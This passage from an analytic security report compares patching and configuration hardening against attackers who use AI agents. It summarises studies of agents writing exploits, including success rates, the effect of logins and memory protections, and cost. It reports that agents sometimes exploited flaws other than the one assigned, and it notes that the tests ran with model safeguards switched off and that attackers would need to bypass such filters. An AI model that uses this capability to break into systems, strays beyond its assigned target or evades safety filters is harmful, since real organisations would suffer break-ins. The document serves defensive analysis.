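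This weakens Shaikh's finding that the success rate stayed near 68% whether a flaw's EPSS score was high or low. If nearly all the failures are building failures, a flat rate doesn't show that low-scoring flaws are as easy to exploit on real servers as high-scoring ones. Quantro makes a similar argument, noting that 73% of the flaws its agents exploited had EPSS scores below 0.25. But most flaws have low scores (95% of those in Shaikh's sample were below 0.1), so a large share of the exploited flaws would have low scores even if the agents did better on high-scoring ones.

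Quantro co-founder Mehul Revankar says in Techstrong TV's *Quantro Security Reframes AI Vulnerability Exploitation* that the company's agents can also set up vulnerable machines, try to exploit them and verify the results. Callahan describes two useful controls: an exploit counts only if it fails against the patched version and a harmless input does not trigger the success signal.

Because of the first of those controls, the patch stopped all 2,183 exploits by definition. Quantro had no matching control for hardening, though it could easily have added one by running each exploit against the vulnerable version with the maker's default settings and a login switched on. The announcement mentions neither the default settings nor a login, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,183 would still have worked.

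These studies measure the chance that an agent can write a working exploit when the preconditions hold. The chance of a break-in is roughly that figure multiplied by the chance that the preconditions hold. If an agent succeeds on 72% of flaws and a particular server meets the preconditions for 10% of them, about 7% of the flaws are usable against it. Better agents can push the 72% towards 100%, but the share of usable flaws can't rise above 10% unless the server's settings change or someone finds an exploit with less demanding preconditions.

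A failed attempt is poor evidence that a flaw is safe, though. CVE-GENIE had succeeded on 316 of the 603 flaws in Shaikh's sample, and FORGE succeeded on another 182, bringing the total to 498, or 83%. An attacker with two systems can therefore often succeed where one fails.

### Logins and services with many parts

In one study, agents struggled with exactly the obstacles that these targets leave out. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three agent programs, each with three AI models, on 80 flaws in web software. The agents had to set up the software, find the flaw and exploit it. The best combination of program and model succeeded on only 22.5% of the flaws, given three tries at each.

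The best combination succeeded on 63% of one type of flaw in code libraries, where setting up the target mostly meant installing a package. It had no success with SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as a database command. Those targets needed a web server and a database working together, and usually a login.

Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of logins on 12 SQL injection flaws. The table gives the share of flaws the agents triggered. The averages are calculated from the published results for all nine combinations.

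| What the agent received | Best combination | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| A valid login token | 67% | 50% |
| A prompt to log in by itself | 50% | 28% |
| No help with the login | 8% | 3% |

The two drops probably have different causes. When an agent fails after being told to log in by itself, the main problem is lack of skill, made worse here by rules that banned web browsers. Newer models should do much better. The fall from 28% to 3% happened partly because the agent lacked information. A better model may work out where the login page is, but it can't deduce a strong password it hasn't been given. With only 12 flaws, a single success adds about 8 percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

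The models in that study are now well over a year old. CVE-GENIE, tested at about the same time with different models, succeeded on 11 of 21 SQL injection flaws, so the 0% was not a general limit. CVE-GENIE still did much better on libraries (73%) than on web applications (45%). FORGE doesn't show that agents have closed this gap, because it replaces complicated services with small applications.

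Two other cases are better evidence that defenders shouldn't rely on a system's complexity to stop an agent. The models that beat AISI's Zero Energy network in 2026 started without a company login and worked through many connected machines. The PaperCut attacker's agents broke into hundreds of real servers.

### What memory protections add

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) switched defences on and off, which the cheaper studies didn't do. The test has 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an attack that ran unauthorised code. The academic members of the team designed the test, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took part.

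With the defences off, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, exploited 157 of the 898. The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated only the attacks that had worked.

| Model | Defences off | Defences on | Share that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Four weaker models together | 38 | 0 | 0% |

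The defences stopped most attacks by every model, but a smaller share of those by stronger models. GPT-5.4 got 3 attacks through and GPT-5.5 got 21, though the tested versions are dated only seven weeks apart. Newer models have since overtaken all of those tested, so the best current ones would probably get more attacks through.

Nearly all the defences in the test are memory protections, which work differently from the settings in the rest of this debate. One places code and data at random addresses, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Another puts a secret value in memory that shows when something has overwritten the data next to it. A third limits the damage that a corrupted object in V8 can do. In each case the attacker can still reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw, but has trouble exploiting it. A feature setting like Tomcat's works earlier, by stopping the attacker's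 request from reaching the faulty code.

The results therefore can't show how well feature settings hold up. The one exception in the test is a Linux setting called user namespaces, which decides whether ordinary programs can reach parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators. Turning it off is much like turning off io_uring. But the researchers changed it together with address randomisation, so its separate effect is unknown. With both changed, Mythos Preview went from 12 kernel exploits to 3 and GPT-5.5 from 22 to 8.

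Exploits for memory flaws also cost far more than $3. Running GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per flaw attempted, and it succeeded on 120 of 898, so each working exploit cost roughly $260 with the defences off. CVE-GENIE's set contains few memory flaws, and Shaikh left out 37 of them, about 4% of the set.

Raising the time limit from two hours to six helped the stronger model, Mythos Preview, which was still finding new exploits well after the two-hour mark. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits. The cost of longer runs is a real defence when attackers can't afford them, but it weakens as agents get cheaper to run.

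The agents also exploited flaws other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did so in 69 of the 226 targets it broke into, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for another. A setting or patch that blocks only one flaw offers little protection against an attacker who does this.

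All these results come from models with their safeguards switched off for research. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any flaw. An attacker has to bypass such filters or use a model without them, which may be weaker.

### Effort and hard barriers

Defences that only add effort should weaken against attackers who use AI, while hard barriers should hold. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what an attacker gains from trying again.

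| Defence | What another attempt gains |
|---|---|
| The vulnerable feature is off | Nothing |
| A firewall rule blocks the connection | Nothing, if the rule is right |
| A login needs a long random key | Practically nothing |
| A login needs a weak password | One more guess |
| Memory addresses are random | Often one more guess |
| The service is at an unusual address | A little more of the search done |

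If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose an exploit has to guess which of 256 locations holds the code it needs, and the code moves after each attempt. A single attempt has a 0.4% chance of working, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is 98%. If the exploit needs a feature that is switched off, *p* is zero, so repeated attempts don't improve the odds.

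In ExploitGym, some of the attacks that survived address randomisation worked by guessing the part of an address that was still unknown. Others worked by making the program reveal an address, or by avoiding the need for one. So a protection can fail because a capable attacker finds a cleverer method, as well as through repeated attempts.

Defences that add effort still have some value. A wrong guess often crashes the program, and someone should notice when a server crashes several hundred times in an afternoon. As with segmentation, the delay helps only if somebody responds in time.

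Attackers can also use cheap attempts to find places where a hard barrier is missing, as it was with the fault in AISI's router. Suppose a company has 200 vulnerable servers on which a feature is off by default, and there is a 1% chance per server that somebody has turned it on. The chance that at least one server is open is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. An attacker who had to pick a few servers by hand would probably miss the open one, but an agent can try all 200. The setting still blocks the attack on the other servers, but the company may be no better off if the open one leads to the rest of its network.

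### Thirty flaws and one gateway

The same arithmetic applies to many flaws on a single server. Suppose the server has *k* unpatched flaws, the attacker has an exploit for each, and each exploit needs a different condition that has a 10% chance of being met. The attacker fails only if none of the conditions is met, which has a probability of 0.9^*k* if the conditions are independent. The chance that at least one exploit works is therefore 1 − 0.9^*k*, or 65% for 10 flaws and 96% for 30.

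The 10% is invented, but the model shows how nearly free attempts change the risk. An attacker who can try only 3 of the 30 exploits has a 27% chance of getting in. One who can try all 30 has a 96% chance, even though the settings and exploits are the same.

Suppose the defender either patches some of the flaws or puts the server behind a login gateway, a shared barrier that fails 5% of the time.

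| What the defender does | Chance that an attacker who tries everything gets in |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% |
| Patches 15 of the 30 flaws | 79% |
| Patches 24 | 47% |
| Patches 29 | 10% |
| Patches all 30 | 0% |
| Adds the gateway and patches nothing | About 5% |
| Adds the gateway and patches 24 | About 2% |

Here, each patch lowers the risk more than the one before it, from half a percentage point for the first to ten points for the last. A team that patches four-fifths of its flaws therefore removes only about half of the risk. If the team knows which conditions its server meets, it needs to patch only the usable flaws, which are on average 3 of the 30.

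The gateway does better than 24 patches because an attacker has to get past it before trying any of the 30 exploits. It would still do better if it failed just under about 49% of the time. However, the comparison favors the gateway because the model assumes that it blocks access to every flaw, which it can't do on a public website.

### When the chances are linked

Real preconditions are rarely independent. Suppose all 30 flaws need the same optional feature, and it is on at 10% of companies. The average risk is then 10%, rather than the 96% it would be if the preconditions were independent, because either all the exploits can work or none can. Patching 24 of the flaws doesn't lower that figure, since an attacker needs only one of the remaining six. Switching the feature off blocks all 30. A setting that looks specific to one flaw becomes a shared barrier when many flaws depend on it, which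 is why Google's restriction of io_uring gave more protection than a single patch would have.

Conditions are also linked because some administrators are more careful than others. If 80% of companies are careful, with a 2% chance that any given condition is met, and 20% are careless, with a 42% chance, the average is still 10%.

| Company | Risk with 30 flaws | Risk after patching 24 |
|---|---|---|
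| Careful | 45% | 11% |
| Careless | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| Average of all companies | 56% | 28% |

The average risk is well below the independent model's 96%, but a careless company's risk is much higher than that average. Even after patching 24 flaws, it remains almost certain to lose to an attacker who tries everything. If it first tightened its settings to the careful standard, its risk would fall to 45% before any patching, and the same 24 patches would then reduce it to 11%. The final risk is the same whichever job comes first, but this company gains far more from its first week of work if it starts with the settings. A careful company already has those settings, so its week is better spent patching.

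That conclusion depends on the company leaving some flaws unpatched. If it can install all 30 patches in a week, for example because one update contains them all, it should do that first.

If the gateway's 5% means that 5% of gateways have a fault that lets attackers through, repeating the same attack on a sound gateway achieves nothing, and the risk stays at 5%. If it means that each new method of attack has a 5% chance of working, an attacker with 20 independent methods gets through 64% of the time. A login protected only by passwords that staff choose themselves is closer to the second case, because every leaked or guessable password gives an attacker another chance.

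Failures can also be linked across companies. When many companies use the same gateway product, a flaw in it may expose all of them on the same day after years of exposing none. The long-run average could still be 5%, but on that day attackers could reach the 30 unpatched flaws behind each gateway, and no company could patch them all before the first agents arrived.

A second barrier helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two barriers that each fail 5% of the time would both fail 0.25% of the time if their failures were independent. If the same stolen administrator password opens both, they will both fail at a rate much closer to 5%.

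## How the two defences compare in breach data and in upkeep

The advice that careless companies should fix their settings first rested on invented risk figures. Insurers have real data on which customers had an incident, and some also ask customers about their defences. Those insurers can compare incident rates at firms that harden well or patch quickly with rates at firms that don't.

### Insured firms and their incidents

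The best-known comparison is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan published in 2023. The group's insurance broker, Marsh, gives customers a long questionnaire about their security. Analysts matched the answers with US claims records from November 2020 to November 2021, counting paid claims and reports of events that caused no insured loss. Marsh describes the sample as "hundreds of responses".

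For each question, the analysts divided the incident rate among firms that answered no by the rate among firms that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means firms without the control had incidents twice as often.

| What the firm does | Ratio | Firms that do it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses tools that enforce and redeploy configuration settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Aims to patch high-severity flaws (CVSS 7.0 to 8.9) within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
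| Aims to patch critical flaws (CVSS 9.0 to 10.0) within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The first row is what Marsh McLennan calls hardening, which had the highest ratio of any control in the study. Managing administrator rights on desktop computers had the next highest, at 2.92.

The hardening question covers only whether tools enforce a firm's settings, so a firm with weak settings could answer yes, while one whose staff applied strict settings by hand would have to answer no. The 5.58 is therefore evidence for keeping settings in place more than for any particular setting. The patching questions cover only targets, which many firms probably miss, since the median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to fix a KEV flaw.

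If the ratios were purely causal, giving the configuration tools to the 4% of firms without them would prevent about 15% of all incidents. Getting the 76% of firms without a seven-day target for high-severity flaws to adopt one would prevent about 47%. On Marsh McLennan's own numbers, the typical firm already has the tools and would gain more from patching, although Marsh McLennan concludes that firms should prioritise hardening.

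### Why the ratios may mislead

The ratios almost certainly reflect more than the effect of the controls themselves. A firm that enforces its settings automatically probably also has more security staff and newer equipment. The analysts looked at each control separately and acknowledge that firms with one control tend to have others.

A control that does nothing can still look effective in this kind of comparison if badly run firms are more likely to lack it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 900 are well run and have a 3% chance of an incident each year, and 100 are badly run and have a 20% chance. All but 18 of the well-run firms and 22 of the badly run ones have the control. The firms without it would have incidents about 2.8 times as often as the firms with it, a higher ratio than either patching target achieved.

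Something similar seems to happen in real data. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of organisations with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login factor doesn't help restore files, so the organisations that use one are probably better prepared in general.

In Marsh McLennan's data, firms that required multi-factor authentication for administrators had slightly more incidents than firms that didn't (a ratio of 0.85). The extra login step is unlikely to have caused break-ins, so the ratio must partly reflect chance or other differences between the firms.

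Chance affects the hardening estimate most because so few firms lacked hardening. In a sample of 500, 20 firms would lack it. If 6 of those 20 (30%) and 24 of the other 480 (5%) had an incident, the rate would be 6 times as high among firms without hardening. If, by chance, only 3 of the 20 (15%) had an incident, it would be 3 times as high.

### Later rankings

Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They ranked reducing the attack surface first, which includes hardening and closing unneeded network ports, and patching speed second. The evidence for the first-place ranking includes Marsh McLennan's 5.58 figure, so the review does not independently confirm that figure. However, one of the university studies found that the number of open ports on large companies' networks predicted signs of compromise.

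The evidence for patching speed is better in one way, because some of it comes from scans that record what firms actually do. Two scanning companies each worked with Marsh on a study, and patching speed was the second-strongest predictor of claims in both. In the first study, the strongest predictor was the scanning company's overall security score, which includes patching speed.

Woods and Seymour both work for the cyber insurer Coalition, whose claims data is included in the 18 studies. Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers running software that its maker no longer supported, which faster patching can't fix, were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

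Hardening and patching may explain little of the difference in breaches between firms. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security measures to the model explained only another 3%. A hosting company can't reduce that exposure without turning away customers.

Marsh McLennan updated its analysis in August 2025, but the published summaries differ on hardening. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) ranks incident response planning fifth and lists network hardening among the four controls above it. The version the company distributed through Business Wire ranks planning fourth and doesn't mention hardening. Neither version lists patching among the controls ranked above planning.

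Firms that patched more often still had better outcomes in the new data, and automated patching stood out for reducing risk, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Having a target for patching critical flaws no longer distinguishes the firms that patch quickly, because nearly every firm has one. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms with such a target rose from 53% to 89% in two years.

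### The Lancaster study of 200 flaws

Claims records like these don't show which flaw an attacker used. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), a Lancaster University study, started from the flaws instead. It tested Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations for basic security. The scheme has five groups of controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching.

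The researchers picked 200 flaws at random from the CVE lists for 2013 and 2014 and judged on paper whether the five controls would stop a remote attacker from exploiting them with freely available tools. The controls fully stopped attacks on 131 of the flaws and partly stopped attacks on 61, in 59 cases because users had to wait for the vendor's patch. They did not stop attacks on the other 8, which were in products that nobody could fix, so the only defence was not to install them.

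Patching helped against 175 of the 200 flaws (87.5%), while malware protection helped against only 10%. The other four controls fully or partly stopped at most 17 of the 25 flaws that patching did not help against.

The method favoured patching, so its win is less decisive than it looks. The sample included only flaws with CVE numbers, most of which vendors fix, and so left out problems such as weak passwords and badly placed files, which never get a number. The researchers also often credited several controls, such as a patch, a firewall and a secure setting, with stopping the same flaw, without recording whether one of them would have been enough. The number of flaws that settings alone could have stopped may therefore be well above 17.

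*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later peer-reviewed version by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, covers only the 137 flaws that affected at least one of four real small businesses. The controls fully stopped 95 of these, partly stopped 40 and did not stop the other 2. Patching again helped most often, followed by secure configuration. The researchers assumed that the businesses would install every patch promptly, but acknowledged that this may not happen in practice.

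The British government still cites the 2015 study as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of flaws. That figure includes flaws the controls only partly mitigate, nearly all of which stay open until a patch arrives. Woods and Seymour add that the Lancaster team drew its flaws at random, whereas real attackers choose which ones to exploit. The flaws also date from more than ten years ago, when no attacker had agents that could try them all.

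### Claims by certified organisations

Newer evidence on Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. DSIT, the government department responsible for the scheme, commissioned the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The Record reports that a minister put the figure at 92% in October 2024. Expressed as Marsh McLennan's ratios, these figures would be 5 and 12.5.

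These effects are large, but they can't be credited to hardening or patching alone because the certificate requires both. Certified organisations are also unusual. They numbered about 31,000 in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. Many told DSIT's evaluators that they would probably have put the controls in place anyway.

Looking only at organisations that certified because they had to would reduce this problem. About 35% of the certified organisations in DSIT's survey gave government contract requirements as their main reason. If their claims also fell by 80% after certification, that would be much better evidence that the controls work.

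The government can't do this with its own records. In *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister said the government holds no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the previous 12 months.

### Weaknesses inside the network

A study that starts from CVEs will mostly miss reused passwords and excessive permissions, which dominate the findings of XM Cyber's *The State of Exposure Management in 2024* (2024). XM Cyber sells software that maps the routes an intruder could take through a network to a company's most important systems. It published an analysis by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, of anonymised results from hundreds of thousands of assessments made with this software. XM Cyber has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells an alternative to long lists of CVEs.

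| Source of the weakness | Share of all exposures | Share of those that threaten critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs | Under 1% | 11% |
| Active Directory, which manages Windows accounts and permissions | 80% | About a third |

The first column depends heavily on how XM Cyber counts exposures. An exposure is one attack technique combined with one target, such as a computer or an account. If a company uses the same administrator password on 500 laptops and has one unpatched gateway, the password could count as 500 exposures and the gateway as one. Also, 74% of exposures were dead ends for an intruder.

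The second column is more useful, and it makes CVEs look more important. They account for under 1% of exposures but 11% of the dangerous ones, while Active Directory's share falls from 80% to about a third. A single CVE exposure was therefore more than 20 times as likely to threaten a critical system as a single Active Directory exposure. This comparison is rough. An article by an XM Cyber marketing manager, which Vulners reposted, suggests that the CVE figures cover only flaws that let an attacker run code remotely on on-premises machines.

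Still, most of the dangerous exposures were not CVEs, and patching cannot fix problems such as reused passwords. XM Cyber found problems with stored or shared logins at 79% of organisations. Its maps start from possible entry points, so they show how an attack would spread better than how it would start. Similarly, in the PaperCut campaign, a missing patch let the attacker in, and two of the three routes to full control of the domain relied on configuration mistakes.

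### The work of keeping each in place

There seems to be no good measurement of how much upkeep patching and hardening each require in the same organisation, though the kinds of work involved are clearer.

| | Patch | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the start | Test it, arrange any outage, install it | Find out who uses the feature, test the change, make it |
| Work that recurs | Another patch for each new flaw | Checking that the setting still holds |
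| What it may break | Anything in the updated software | Anything that depends on the feature |
| How the protection disappears | Somebody restores an old version | Drift, exceptions, new machines without the setting |

Monthly patches that each need a 30-minute restart take a server down for six hours a year, even if attackers never exploit the flaws they fix. Turning off an unused feature may need only one restart. But a hardening setting can remove something people need for their work, which a patch usually doesn't do.

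The Lancaster team found two businesses that could not limit themselves to one up-to-date browser, though doing so would be good hardening for most offices. A finance company kept several versions of several browsers because its banks' websites each required particular ones, and a web developer needed all the major browsers to test its clients' sites. The researchers suggested that the developer use one current browser for general work and open the others only on clients' pages. That keeps most of the benefit, as long as the staff remember to do it.

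Patches can also remove functions that people need. Of the 145 faulty AI-written patches that Team Atlanta found, 55 changed what the program normally does. If software makers start publishing patches like these, users will have to test more carefully while attackers leave them less time for testing.

Failed settings tend to be harder to notice than failed patches. A server that crashes after a patch gets attention within minutes, but one that starts accepting uploads again appears to work normally. *Asking Security Practitioners* (May, Biermann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 41 security practitioners in Europe, all of whom had dealt with flaws caused by configuration. They generally learned of these flaws through security incidents or word of mouth, which suggests that routine checks were missing or ineffective.

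The practitioners rated dependencies between components, outdated software and inconsistent settings as the most relevant causes of configuration flaws. If outdated software does cause many of these flaws, prompt updates would reduce both problems. But the survey was small and relied on the researchers' own contacts, and 90% of the respondents worked in software development. It also can't show how common configuration flaws are, because every respondent had already encountered one.

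Individual organisations' XM Cyber scores rose and fell throughout 2023 as their networks and the simulated attacks changed. Organisations with high scores improved over the year, while those with low scores got worse. XM Cyber presents this as a widening gap, but it appears to have sorted the organisations by their latest scores. Organisations that declined were therefore more likely to end up in the low group, so some of the gap would have appeared even if scores had moved at random.

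Exceptions build up more slowly than other kinds of drift. Somebody opens a firewall for a supplier's two-week project, and nobody closes it afterwards because they aren't sure who still uses it. Ten such decisions can each be reasonable and together leave a network badly exposed. Patching has the same problem when a server gets a temporary exemption that never ends. Mandiant's advice to document every patching exception would work for settings too, especially if each exception had an owner and an expiry date.

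### Checking that a setting still holds

The tools in Marsh McLennan's hardening question work by putting a setting back when it changes. They are a good start, but they can't restore a setting on a machine they don't manage, and they will faithfully restore a wrong setting. A fuller check has six steps:

1. Write the setting down as a statement that somebody can test, such as "our Tomcat servers refuse uploads". Record which machines it covers, why it exists and who owns it.
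2. Read the value that the running software is using. The configuration file may contain a change that the software hasn't loaded yet, or may leave the setting out and rely on a default that a new version could change.
3. Try a harmless version of the forbidden action from where an attacker would be. For the Tomcat example, that means sending a test file from outside the network and confirming that the server refuses it.
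4. Run the same test on an isolated machine where the setting is deliberately wrong. If the test reports that this machine is safe too, the test is broken.
5. Let a tool restore the setting when it changes, and have it alert the owner. Repeated changes usually mean that somebody needs the feature.
6. Repeat the check after every patch, restored backup or network change, and on a regular schedule in between.

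The third step might have caught the router fault in AISI's Zero Energy network, but only if the tester had thought to disguise outside traffic as internal. The fourth step guards against the mistake in Praetorian's Log4j case, where a vulnerable machine looked safe because a filter blocked its reply to the test.

How often to check settings depends on how fast they drift. Suppose a company has 200 servers, and each month 1% of those with the right setting lose it. After a year without checks, about 23 servers would be open to attack. With monthly checks and repairs, about one would be open at a typical moment, and with daily ones there would usually be none.

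Outside assessors can help, because they don't share the administrator's assumptions. Cyber Essentials Plus, the scheme's higher level, adds independent tests on a sample of an organisation's systems. But the certificate lasts a year, and an assessor who tested 10 of the 200 servers at the end of that year would have a nearly 30% chance of missing all 23 open ones.
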